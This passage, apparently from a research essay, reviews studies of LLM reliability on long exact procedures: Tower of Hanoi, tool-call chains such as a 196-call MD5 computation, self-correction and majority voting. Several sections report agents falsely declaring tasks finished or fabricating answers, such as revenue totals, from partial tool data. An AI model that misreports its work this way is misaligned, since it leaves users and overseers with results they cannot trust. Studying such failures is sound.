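Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen acknowledges in the corrected version of the reply that the collapse came well before that. Lawsen argues instead that the models were cutting their answers short, and quotes an output that stopped early to avoid becoming too long. That may explain some failures. But Shojaee and colleagues report that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, and shortening an answer doesn't explain an illegal move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still had difficulty at about 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no output was cut off at a limit of 30,000 tokens, and concludes that token limits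 were not the main constraint.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were correct. The answers took under 5,000 tokens, while the full solution has 32,767 moves. The models could therefore state the procedure correctly, but this doesn't show that they could follow it. The program is also a standard exercise, so they may have reproduced it from their training data.

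Sinha and colleagues gave what seems to be the best explanation of these results. The models made many correct moves before their first error, so they probably had the right plan but made a mistake in carrying it out. That would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since a model that already has the plan gains little from being given it. Shojaee and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same finding because they count following a procedure as part of reasoning, so the dispute is partly about what "reasoning" means. Someone who needs all 255 moves to be right has the same problem either way, although the remedy may differ. A later system made more than a million moves of the puzzle without an error by voting on each one.

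Part of the apparent collapse arises because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99.5% would solve 86% of puzzles with 5 disks, 28% with 8 and under 1% with 10, which looks like a sudden drop when plotted against the number of disks. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. If half of the runs go wrong by move 40, a constant rate implies that only 58% complete the 31 moves needed for 5 disks, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of the 5-disk puzzles. The same model got past move 100 with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12, so its error rate must have depended on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves.

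Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the random choice of tokens caused the failure. They set DeepSeek-R1 to pick the most probable token every time, and it still collapsed at 8 disks. With random choice it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not errors in execution, because the most probable token can itself be wrong.

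### A gradual cause for a sudden collapse

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a theory of how small inaccuracies could produce a sharp drop. They consider tasks that repeat a simple operation over many similar items, such as reversing a list, adding long numbers or solving the Tower of Hanoi. At each step a model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter, using a mechanism called attention. Raju and Netrapalli assume that attention is always slightly off, that the inaccuracies accumulate with the length of the task, and that the model produces a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. For a task of length c, this gives an accuracy of

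γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete form. r measures how noisy the model is, and q is roughly the number of directions in which an answer can go wrong. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this with the formula for independent errors, with both set to give 50% at a length of 100.

| Length of task | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with accumulating noise (q = 2) |
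| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays close to perfect for a while and then drops quickly, even though no part of the model has stopped working. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula for accumulating noise on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, while the formula for independent errors fitted poorly. The accumulating-noise formula failed completely in one case, which they attributed to an additional effect and fixed by modifying the problem. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit a curve without describing its cause, so the theory of attention behind the formula remains less certain than the shape of the curve.

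That shape matters for the foreseeability claim. In the table's example, a user who tried the model on tasks of length 25 would see almost no failures and have little warning that it fails five times out of six at length 200.

### Tests of newer models

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight newer models on logical proofs. Each model received a program in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules, and had to decide whether a given statement followed from it. Each kind of statement had exactly one rule, so the model never had to choose between rules. It only had to replace each statement with its conditions, and those with their own conditions, until it reached the facts.

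Once the proofs were more than 10 levels deep, most models' accuracy approached 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with the leading model to depth 12, and then its accuracy dropped sharply. GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate to about depth 16, but got only 67% right at depth 20. Depth understates the amount of work, because a rule can have several conditions, each needing its own chain of rules. Every rule and fact in the program was necessary for the proof, and the typical program grew from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22.

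A model could reach 67% accuracy by working out only a third of the answers and guessing the rest. Many models increasingly answered that the statement was unprovable, whether it was or not. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements, but the summary of its reasoning correctly named the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. Some of its correct answers were probably luck, so judging a long procedure by its final answer alone is risky.

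Because deeper proofs came with longer programs, Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second test to separate the effects of depth and length. They asked four open models about shallow and deep statements within the same programs, all about 2,600 tokens long. Average accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. With a program of only 133 tokens, accuracy at depth 0 had been 99%. Depth and length each reduced accuracy to a similar degree. The researchers capped most models' output at 64,000 tokens, and a higher cap might improve the results for the deepest proofs.

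*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the steps of how-to guides in shuffled order and asked them to restore the original order. GPT-5.6-sol did so exactly for 86.8% of guides with two steps but only 33.1% of those with nine or more. Its sequences for the longer guides were usually close, and a score that gives credit for near misses fell only from 86.8 to 76.6.

The test measures whether a model knows the right order of steps, which is part of planning. The model never carries out the steps, so this decline doesn't show a fall in step accuracy. Rahmani and colleagues point out that the exact score is also too strict, because some steps can change places without harm. Longer guides offer more chances for such swaps, so part of the decline may come from marking equally good answers wrong. When GPT-5.6-sol wrote whole plans itself, an automated judge found no critical failure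 in 92.1% of them. Length also didn't make every task harder. Gemini 3 Flash found a planted wrong step in 68.5% of four-step guides and 80.3% of those with nine or more steps, perhaps because a longer guide gives more clues about what belongs in it.

Success also falls with length for models from late 2026, at least on a much more demanding task. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional worlds in which each event must trigger the next. Working in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it worked in another program, Codex CLI, so the software around a model evidently matters too. Building such a world also requires design and programming, so the decline can't be attributed to execution alone.

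### When mistakes have effects outside the context

In the running-sum task and the puzzles, the model has no tools to do part of the work or expose an error, and its mistakes exist only in its text. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, gpt-oss-120b made more than 190 tool calls to compute one MD5 checksum, and the tools did the arithmetic. The lengths that models reach alone are therefore a poor estimate of how far an agent with good tools can get. They also don't measure how often an agent would notice and undo a mistake.

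The remedies may not transfer either. Removing errors from an agent's history, an obvious response to self-conditioning, can make the agent less accurate if the errors remain in its environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, where agents use tools to fill in a plan, such as a week of meals. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value. When they altered the history to say that the agent had entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan, the models got 44% of the next few entries right, compared with 50% when the mistake stayed in the history. A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised the figure to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content.

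A second experiment, in which agents worked with simulated phone and computer apps, varied whether a change to a database had actually gone through and whether a message reported success or failure. When the change hadn't gone through, the models completed 28% of the tasks after a message reporting success and 45% after one reporting failure. When it had gone through, they completed 49% after a message reporting success and 38% after one reporting failure. So for an agent that has just assigned an address to the wrong customer, a history without the mistake helps only if someone has also corrected the database.

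Tool feedback doesn't always reveal such a mistake. Pakhomov and colleagues drew their plan-filling cases from 1,350 runs, in which agents declared the job finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those, the plan still contained a wrong value, and the agent had received a message confirming that the value had been entered successfully.

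## Experiments on handing steps to tools

### What a tool takes over

A calculator adds correctly, and a working database returns the stored date of birth every time. An agent that hands such operations to a tool avoids the errors it would have made itself. It still has to choose the right call, fill in the inputs, keep the calls in order and stop when the job is done. For example, a calculator wouldn't have helped much in the running-sum experiment, where the hard part was carrying the total forward.

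*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) lists seven kinds of tool-call error from earlier research: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, badly formatted output, and inputs with the wrong name, type or value. In an exact procedure, a wrong value is probably the worst of these, because software can reject an invented function name but will still look up customer 321 when the agent should have entered 312.

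Wrong values are also hard to eliminate. *HyperTool* (2026) let agents bundle many tool calls into one block of code instead of issuing them one at a time. In its error analysis, wrong choices of tool fell from 8.3% to zero, but wrong inputs fell only from 22.0% to 19.2%. Models can make mistakes even when simply copying a long list of values. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) asked models to copy lists of high-precision numbers into a Python program. Some models reliably copied 100 numbers, but none copied 300 or 500 perfectly. The test counted a reformatted number as wrong even if its value was right, which is stricter than most jobs require.

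Copying errors disappear if the values never pass through the model's text. For example, the model can write a script that copies customers' addresses from the shop's old database to the new one, without writing out any addresses itself. But when an agent calls tools one at a time, it usually has to copy the output of one call into the next.

### Computing a checksum in 196 calls

MD5 is a standard algorithm that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint called a digest. An error in any intermediate value gives a completely different digest, so a model can't guess the answer or get it nearly right. An ordinary program computes the digest almost instantly, but in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian deliberately split the algorithm into small tools and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, call them one by one.

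The algorithm keeps four 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d, and updates them in 64 rounds. Each round took three calls:

1. The first call returned two constants for the round.
2. The second combined b, c and d into a value f, and also returned an index showing which of sixteen pieces of the text to use.
3. The third mixed a, b, f, the constants and that piece of text into a new number.

The model then had to shift the four numbers without a tool: d became a, c became d, b became c, and the new number became b. With two calls to set up, three for each of the 64 steps, and two to finish, the whole procedure took 196 calls.

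The researchers logged 105 sessions on one provider's servers. Of these, 34 produced a digest, and 21 of the digests were correct. The paper's success rate of 62% counts only the completed runs. The rate across all logged sessions is 20%, which is probably too low because the unfinished sessions include some aborted development runs.

With 99% accuracy per call, the chance of getting all 196 calls right is 0.99^196, or 14%. A 62% success rate corresponds to 99.75% accuracy per call, and a 20% rate to 99.2%. Pai and Xian take their result as evidence that the exponential decay is not a fundamental barrier. The result shows that a fairly small model can be accurate enough for 196 calls, but at 99.75% per call, a run on a text needing twice as many rounds would succeed only about 38% of the time. The 62% figure is also a rough estimate from 34 completed runs, and the true rate could be anywhere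 from about 45% to 76%.

The researchers knew the right value of every call, so they could find exactly where each run went wrong. The tools never made a mistake. To check that one slip was enough to explain a failure, the researchers put the first wrong value into a correct MD5 program and compared the resulting digest with the model's. In each failed run, a single error had spread through the rest of the calculation. The most common error was in moving the four numbers along, the part of each round that no tool handled. A tool that returned all four numbers in their new places would probably have prevented many of these failures.

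In another recurring error, the model jumped from round 39 straight to round 48 in seven long runs, none of them successful. The algorithm's rounds come in four groups of 16, and the missing ones are the second half of the third group. A couple of runs also skipped rounds 24 to 31, the second half of the second group. Eight missing rounds make 24 missing calls, which would explain why some runs finished after 172 calls instead of 196. Independent random slips wouldn't keep landing on the same rounds. This regularity makes the fault easy to guard against once someone has found it, for example by having ordinary software count the rounds, but there was no sign of it in the first 39 rounds.

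Success depended most on whether the model's earlier reasoning stayed in its context. When the software removed that reasoning, the success rate fell sharply, even though the model, instructions and input were the same. Putting the same text back as an ordinary message didn't help, and the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. The model still had the information, so it may have failed because OpenAI trained it to find its reasoning in a particular place. Many of the 71 sessions without a digest look similar, since nearly half stopped within the first 24 calls.

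This complicates the running-sum experiment's suggestion that deleting earlier reasoning might protect thinking models from self-conditioning. The same change can evidently help one model on one task and make another fail. Reliability can also depend on who runs the model, because some providers' software rejects the earlier reasoning. On a second provider's servers, 73 sessions produced two digests, both wrong.

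In the most demanding version, Pai and Xian replaced the tools with more copies of gpt-oss-120b. These workers settled each operation by majority vote over three attempts. Their typical mistake was to reach the right sum but subtract the wrong multiple of 2^32 when reducing it to 32 bits, and voting removed most of these errors. Together, the workers and the model carrying the four numbers could compute a correct digest without an exact calculator. When full runs failed, that model's errors were the cause in the overwhelming majority of cases, and correcting every worker's arithmetic didn't fix a run in which it had made one. So for this procedure, the arithmetic that tools normally take over was easier to make reliable than carrying the numbers.

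### How much a perfect solver helps

*The Deterministic Horizon* tested models with a tool that does nearly the whole job. In its main task, a model gets a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and has to put them into a target order by swapping neighbouring items. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and it ranged from 1 to 60. Twelve models attempted the puzzles by written reasoning alone, and again with access to a solver, a program that searches for the shortest solution.

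Without the solver, accuracy dropped to 50% at a depth of 19 or 20 swaps for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and at 28 swaps for models with 70 or 72 billion. Models about nine or ten times larger therefore managed only eight or nine more swaps. Across all twelve models, the 50% point ranged from 19 to 31 swaps. The highest was for o3-mini, which is smaller than o3, so size isn't the only factor. Newer models would presumably get further.

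The paper also tested whether a constant error rate could explain the decline. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10. At a constant rate it should have solved 0.78³, or 47%, at depth 30, but it solved 34%. A statistical test on 5,000 puzzles likewise rejected a constant rate. The paper instead fits a formula in which the error rate starts at 2% per step and grows by a tenth of a percentage point with each step after that. Under this formula, the success rate falls to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with 35 if the error rate stayed at 2%.

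I̶t̶ is less clear that execution itself gets worse.

The model has to find the swaps as well as apply them, and deeper puzzles may be harder to plan. The paper uses puzzle depth as a stand-in for a step's position in the model's reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of position from the effect of harder planning.

On puzzles deeper than 20, models got 76–94% right with the solver and 17–42% without it. The solver was exact, and the remaining failures came from errors in formatting, parsing and copying between the model and the solver. Smaller models had more of these failures. GPT-4o's accuracy with the solver still fell from 94% on shallow puzzles to 82% on deep ones, perhaps because longer solutions require more copying.

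The solver helped at every depth, not just beyond some threshold. Whether a tool "becomes necessary", in the words of the paper's subtitle, depends on the success rate someone needs. For GPT-4o, the fitted formula gives a limit of about 22 steps at a 50% success rate and 2.4 steps at 95%, so almost any exact procedure needs a tool if the required rate is 95%. The experiments didn't include tools that make mistakes, and such mistakes could change the comparison for short tasks.

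### Tools that return wrong data

A failed call does limited harm if it produces a clear error message. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents and found that 43.9% contained at least one hallucinated call, meaning a call based on a false assumption about the agent's environment. Such calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs but also in 32.3% of successful ones, so agents often succeeded despite them. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found no significant correlation between how often models triggered tool errors and how often they succeeded overall, and suggests that error messages may help a model correct its next call.

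Agents are much less likely to notice a tool failure when the tool returns a wrong answer in the right format than when it returns an explicit error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced one fault into each of a series of multi-step tasks. Agents treated explicit errors as a problem 91.3% of the time, but plausible wrong values, such as a number that was off by 20–60%, only 58.8% of the time. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so some of those detections may have been luck. Not every miss was avoidable, since an agent may have nothing to compare a wrong price with.

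A single tool failure can sharply reduce an agent's success rate. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built tasks that mostly took 5 to 15 tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of them with working tools, 49% when a tool failed once with an error message, and about 6% when a tool returned wrong data once, even though repeating the call would have given the right data. A prompt that warned of faulty tools and described ways to recover raised the 6% to 28%. In Kraishan's test, a general instruction to check every result made no difference, so the warning may need to be specific.

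Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, found more directly that the agents' problem was diagnosing failures. They gave agents faulty tools but always left a way to reach the right answer. After a failure, telling the agent what was wrong raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten extra rounds without that information added only 3.5 to 11.5. Most models also did worse on tasks with five or more tools than on tasks with three or fewer; GLM-5.1, for example, fell from 49% to 34%.

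Whether an agent stops or continues with bad data matters a great deal in an exact procedure. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times with faults in their tools. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs and gave a false answer in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave a false answer in 38.3%. One agent received half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the true figure was $48,750. Agents that gave false answers mostly hadn't retried the call, so they seem to have accepted the first data they received.

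The evidence on whether thinking helps is mixed. Kaynar and colleagues found that the rate of false answers rose by 8.3 percentage points when agents didn't write out their reasoning. Kraishan found that three thinking models flagged problems 9.3 points less often than their non-thinking counterparts. But Kraishan could count only the problems that an agent mentioned, and the two groups recovered about equally often.

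Agents may also carry on because they assume they have to give an answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents warned about a suspect result still answered wrongly 70.1% of the time. Explicitly allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%, though the effect varied widely between models.

These tasks are short, and a faulty tool is likely to return more wrong values over a long procedure. If one call in 10,000 silently returned a wrong value during the shop's migration, the agent would receive about four wrong values in 40,000 records. At Kraishan's detection rate, it would notice all of them only about 19% of the time.

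### When a call changes something

Tools can also fail to help over a long run even when they work perfectly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models make 20 successive edits to documents from 52 professional fields. Every second edit reversed the one before, so a perfect model would have ended with the original document. Even the three leading models in the study lost about a quarter of the content on average.

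The researchers then gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models made 8 to 12 calls per edit, or roughly 160 to 240 per run, and their final scores were about 6 points lower than without tools. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The tools added a lot of text to the context, and the models often used them to rewrite files instead of running code that changed only the relevant part. Laban and colleagues had left out edits that a short program could do, and their agent software was basic, so the result doesn't apply to a job like the migration, where a correct script can handle the copying, the counting and the order of the records as well as the arithmetic.

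The model still has to specify the right operation and notice when a result can't be right. A mistake in either can do more damage with a tool than without one, because the tool's actions take effect immediately. A faulty script can give 40,000 customers the wrong address before anyone checks, and a command to delete the old database can run even if the copy is incomplete.

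## Experiments on self-checking and voting

An agent can look for mistakes in a step by reviewing it afterward, or by repeating it several times and comparing the results. Both methods take extra model calls and help only if those calls detect errors the first one missed.

### Early tests of self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. The drop after two rounds was only 13 questions out of 200, but every other model in the study lost accuracy too. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

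Earlier studies had reported gains from the same method. Huang and colleagues traced some of these to software that checked the model's answers against the correct ones and stopped the review as soon as the model got one right. The review could therefore fix wrong answers without spoiling right ones, and GPT-4's accuracy on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. Other gains came from a weak first prompt. On one writing task, moving the review's instructions into the original prompt worked better than reviewing, and adding a review to the better prompt lowered the score from 81.8% to 75.1%.

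The underlying problem was that models couldn't reliably tell whether an answer was right. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer to a maths problem, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Kamoi and colleagues argued in a 2024 survey of the wider literature that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons often made self-correction look better than it was.

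Self-review does the most harm when a model's first answer is probably right. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test on materials science, five non-thinking models changed 342 right answers to wrong ones when they reviewed their work, and corrected only 233 wrong ones. Their accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions but by only 1.1% on hard ones, where they had fewer right answers to lose and more wrong ones to fix. This is a bad sign for self-review in exact procedures, because most of their steps are easy.

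### When checking is easier than solving

With newer models, Stav and colleagues found clear gains, especially on tasks where an answer is easier to check than to find. In one task, the model had to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula was true. Finding values that work can be very hard, but checking them only takes substitution. A second attempt removed about 66% of the errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94% without any right answers becoming wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning problems, however, the same model changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

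Many steps of the shop's migration are easy to check, since the agent can compare a copied date with the original. But even a check that rarely spoils a right answer may do more harm than good. On the logical formulas, DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 68% of its wrong answers and spoiled 0.5% of its right ones. Checking every step at those rates would help an agent with a step accuracy of 95%, make no difference at about 99.3%, and make a more accurate agent worse. A procedure of several thousand steps needs a step accuracy well above 99.3%, so this check would hurt an agent accurate enough to complete it.

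Thinking models can also correct themselves while working on an answer. Researchers measure this by inserting an error into the model's written reasoning and letting it continue. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without special training in reasoning could recover. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the small thinking model Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases on school maths problems and 81.9% on harder ones.

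Models from the R1 family, by contrast, openly corrected fewer than 6% of the inserted errors in school problems, yet in 55–78% of cases they reached the right final answer with the error left uncorrected in their reasoning. This is good enough for a single question but riskier in a long procedure, because a later step may use the wrong value from the context.

Dividing reasoning into separate steps seems to make errors easier to find. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models located the faulty step in their own reasoning and restarted from the last correct one. In tests on eight models, this gave a net gain in correct answers without outside feedback, while some existing methods broke more answers than they fixed.

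### Separate checkers

A check does less damage if it can only accept or reject an answer, and a fresh attempt replaces each rejected answer. Rejecting a right answer then leads to another attempt instead of creating an error. Aksu (2026) calculates in *Odds Law* that if a checker accepts a share β of right answers and a share α of wrong ones, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α.

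Suppose a step is right 99% of the time, which is odds of 99 to 1, and a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Among accepted answers, the odds rise to 396 to 1, so the error rate falls from 1% to 0.25%. A second checker of the same quality would lower it to about 0.06%, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, and having the same model reread the same text adds much less.

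The ideal checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. A good set of software tests comes close for the faults it covers.

A second language model is a weaker checker. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models plan responses to disasters by combining 26 specialised tools. For each task they collected several dozen plans and chose the most common one. They then gave a checking model the tools' specifications and let it choose among the most popular plans. In 181 cases, the vote was wrong but a correct plan was among the top three. The checker found a correct plan in 90 of these, compared with an expected 66 for random choice, but it also overturned 175 correct decisions.

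The checker did so much damage because the vote was usually right, leaving many more correct decisions to overturn than wrong ones to fix. Letting the checker intervene only in close votes removed most of the harm, but even the best cutoff produced just four more correct results overall.

### A million steps without an error

Aksu compares the problem to that of building a reliable machine from unreliable components, which the mathematician John von Neumann took up in a 1956 paper. Von Neumann proposed carrying out each operation several times and taking the majority result at every stage, so that errors could not build up. Voting is simpler with language models because ordinary software can count the votes, whereas von Neumann's voting components could also fail.

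Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. Each model call makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
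2. The software repeats the call until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the position match exactly.
3. The software discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. It makes no attempt to repair the format.

The winning position then goes into the prompt for the next move.

Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers to a step agree with each other, which is the worst case. The vote is then a race between two candidates, and the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). To finish s steps, it has to win s such races:

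(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For the 20-disk puzzle, this gives the following chances of finishing without an error.

| Required lead (k) | 1% of answers wrong | 0.1% of answers wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 2 | practically zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

At an error rate of 1%, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the procedure can be about 99 times longer with the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total cost grows as s ln s. Doubling the length of a million-step job slightly more than doubles its cost.

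The low cost depends on giving each call a single step, because votes have to match exactly and two attempts at a long series of steps rarely do. With 99% step accuracy and the same k, the cost formula implies that giving each call 100 steps would make the job about 2.7 times as expensive, and 1,000 steps about 23,000 times as expensive.

Meyerson and colleagues first measured the error rates of several models on a sample of steps. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-thinking model that made roughly one error per 1,000 short answers, and set k to 3. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

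The vast majority of steps needed only the first few votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. In the wrong answers printed in the paper for this step, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. These answers gave different resulting positions, which split the wrong votes among them.

Discarding overly long or badly formatted answers also removed some of the errors that votes shared. If errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole run. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had become confused early on and continued without making progress.

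### What the million-step run shows

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program solves the Tower of Hanoi, but they wanted to test execution, so they supplied a two-sentence strategy. Every step had one right answer, and the prompt contained everything the model needed to find it. The run shows that voting can make a small model's execution extremely reliable under these conditions, but not that an agent could divide up an unfamiliar job in the same way.

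In a preliminary experiment, a more general version of the system split multiplication problems into smaller ones by itself, and voted on both the splits and the answers. It solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. These problems still have exact answers that a calculator can find.

Parts of the shop's migration suit the method well. If the agent gets 1% of records wrong and its errors are independent, requiring a four-vote lead gives it a 99.96% chance of getting all 40,000 right. Voting also happens before the result goes into the database, so it can prevent an irreversible mistake that a later check could only detect. But each call handles only one record, so other software would have to find the customers who appear twice.

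In the running-sum experiment, majority voting barely helped Gemma3-12B. One likely reason is that the model's earlier turns stayed in its context. Every vote on a new total was based on the same history, including the same earlier mistakes, and repeating the question can't remove an error that the history causes. MAKER's calls didn't include earlier turns, so they avoided this problem. Their answers were also right about 99.9% of the time before voting, and voting works best when the right answer is already by far the most common.

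The run weakens the inability claim for harmful plans that somebody can write out as small, separate steps. In the summer of 2025, leading thinking models made uncorrected errors within a few thousand steps of a running sum. A few months later, a smaller and cheaper model completed a million steps because the software around it had changed. A limit measured on one model working alone is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user could build with it. Inability is a stronger barrier to plans that depend on judgment, long memory or other people's reactions, because such steps are hard to isolate and repeat.

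Meyerson and colleagues expect small steps to make AI safer, since people could restrict and audit what each call sees and does. That is plausible for an operator who wants to supervise the system, but it offers no protection from a malicious user, who would control those restrictions and audits.

### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

Voting on single steps works much less well on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers have to change places along a row by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 143 for n = 11 and 168 for n = 12. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the strategy and had them make one move per call.

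With 11 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs without voting and 76% with a required lead of three votes. With 12 of each colour, it solved the puzzle in only 16% of runs even with voting, although the puzzle was thousands of times shorter than MAKER's.

The difference came from how the errors were distributed. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. In Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero at most steps but above 50% at a few. The model typically chose the right move and then left out one checker when it wrote a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake, but tended to add a checker instead.

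MAKER's formula shows why more votes don't help at such a step. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer wins 40% of the time with a single vote, 23% with a required lead of three votes, and under 2% with a required lead of ten.

Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. The call that makes the next move receives only the current board, without an earlier board that would reveal the missing checker. One bad step then makes the puzzle practically unsolvable, even if the model is nearly perfect on every other step.

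They also tested the two parts of a move separately, with 32 votes on each step. Accuracy on whole steps came close to accuracy on updating the board after a given move. Voting therefore removed most of the errors in choosing moves, but it couldn't make the model better at updating the board. Pushkin and Abbé call this limit the atomic competence barrier. A better description of the board, such as one that gives every checker its own number, might raise the limit, but they haven't tested this.

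Their own remedy, also called LEAD, restores some context. The model first votes on the next move as usual. If the votes are unanimous, the software accepts the answer. Otherwise, the model predicts the next eight moves, starting both from the current board and from the one before it. The software discards any prediction that contradicts a move already made, then takes a vote among the rest on the current move.

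This helps because a step can be hard only when the model starts from a particular point. GPT-5.2 got the hardest step of one puzzle right half the time when it started at that step, and every time when it started two moves earlier. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of puzzles with 12 checkers of each colour and 76% with 13. On the puzzles with 13, LEAD used almost five times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

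Different models mostly found different steps hard, so a group of different models might also get past the hard steps. That depends on how often models from different developers make the same mistakes.

### Errors that voters share

If several voters tend to be wrong on the same cases, they are worth fewer than their number suggests. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives the usual formula for the effective number of independent votes:

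N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as about 2.6 independent ones. As N grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 a thousand votes count as about ten. In the paper's experiments, giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, didn't solve the problem.

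Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. By the formula, that means a correlation of roughly 0.44. The study counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

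The answers were less ambiguous in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, where Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one was right.

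Part of the shortfall came from including weak models, the worst of which scored 57.7%. The vote was still about ten percentage points more accurate than the average model. But if the models' errors had been independent, 15 models with that average accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

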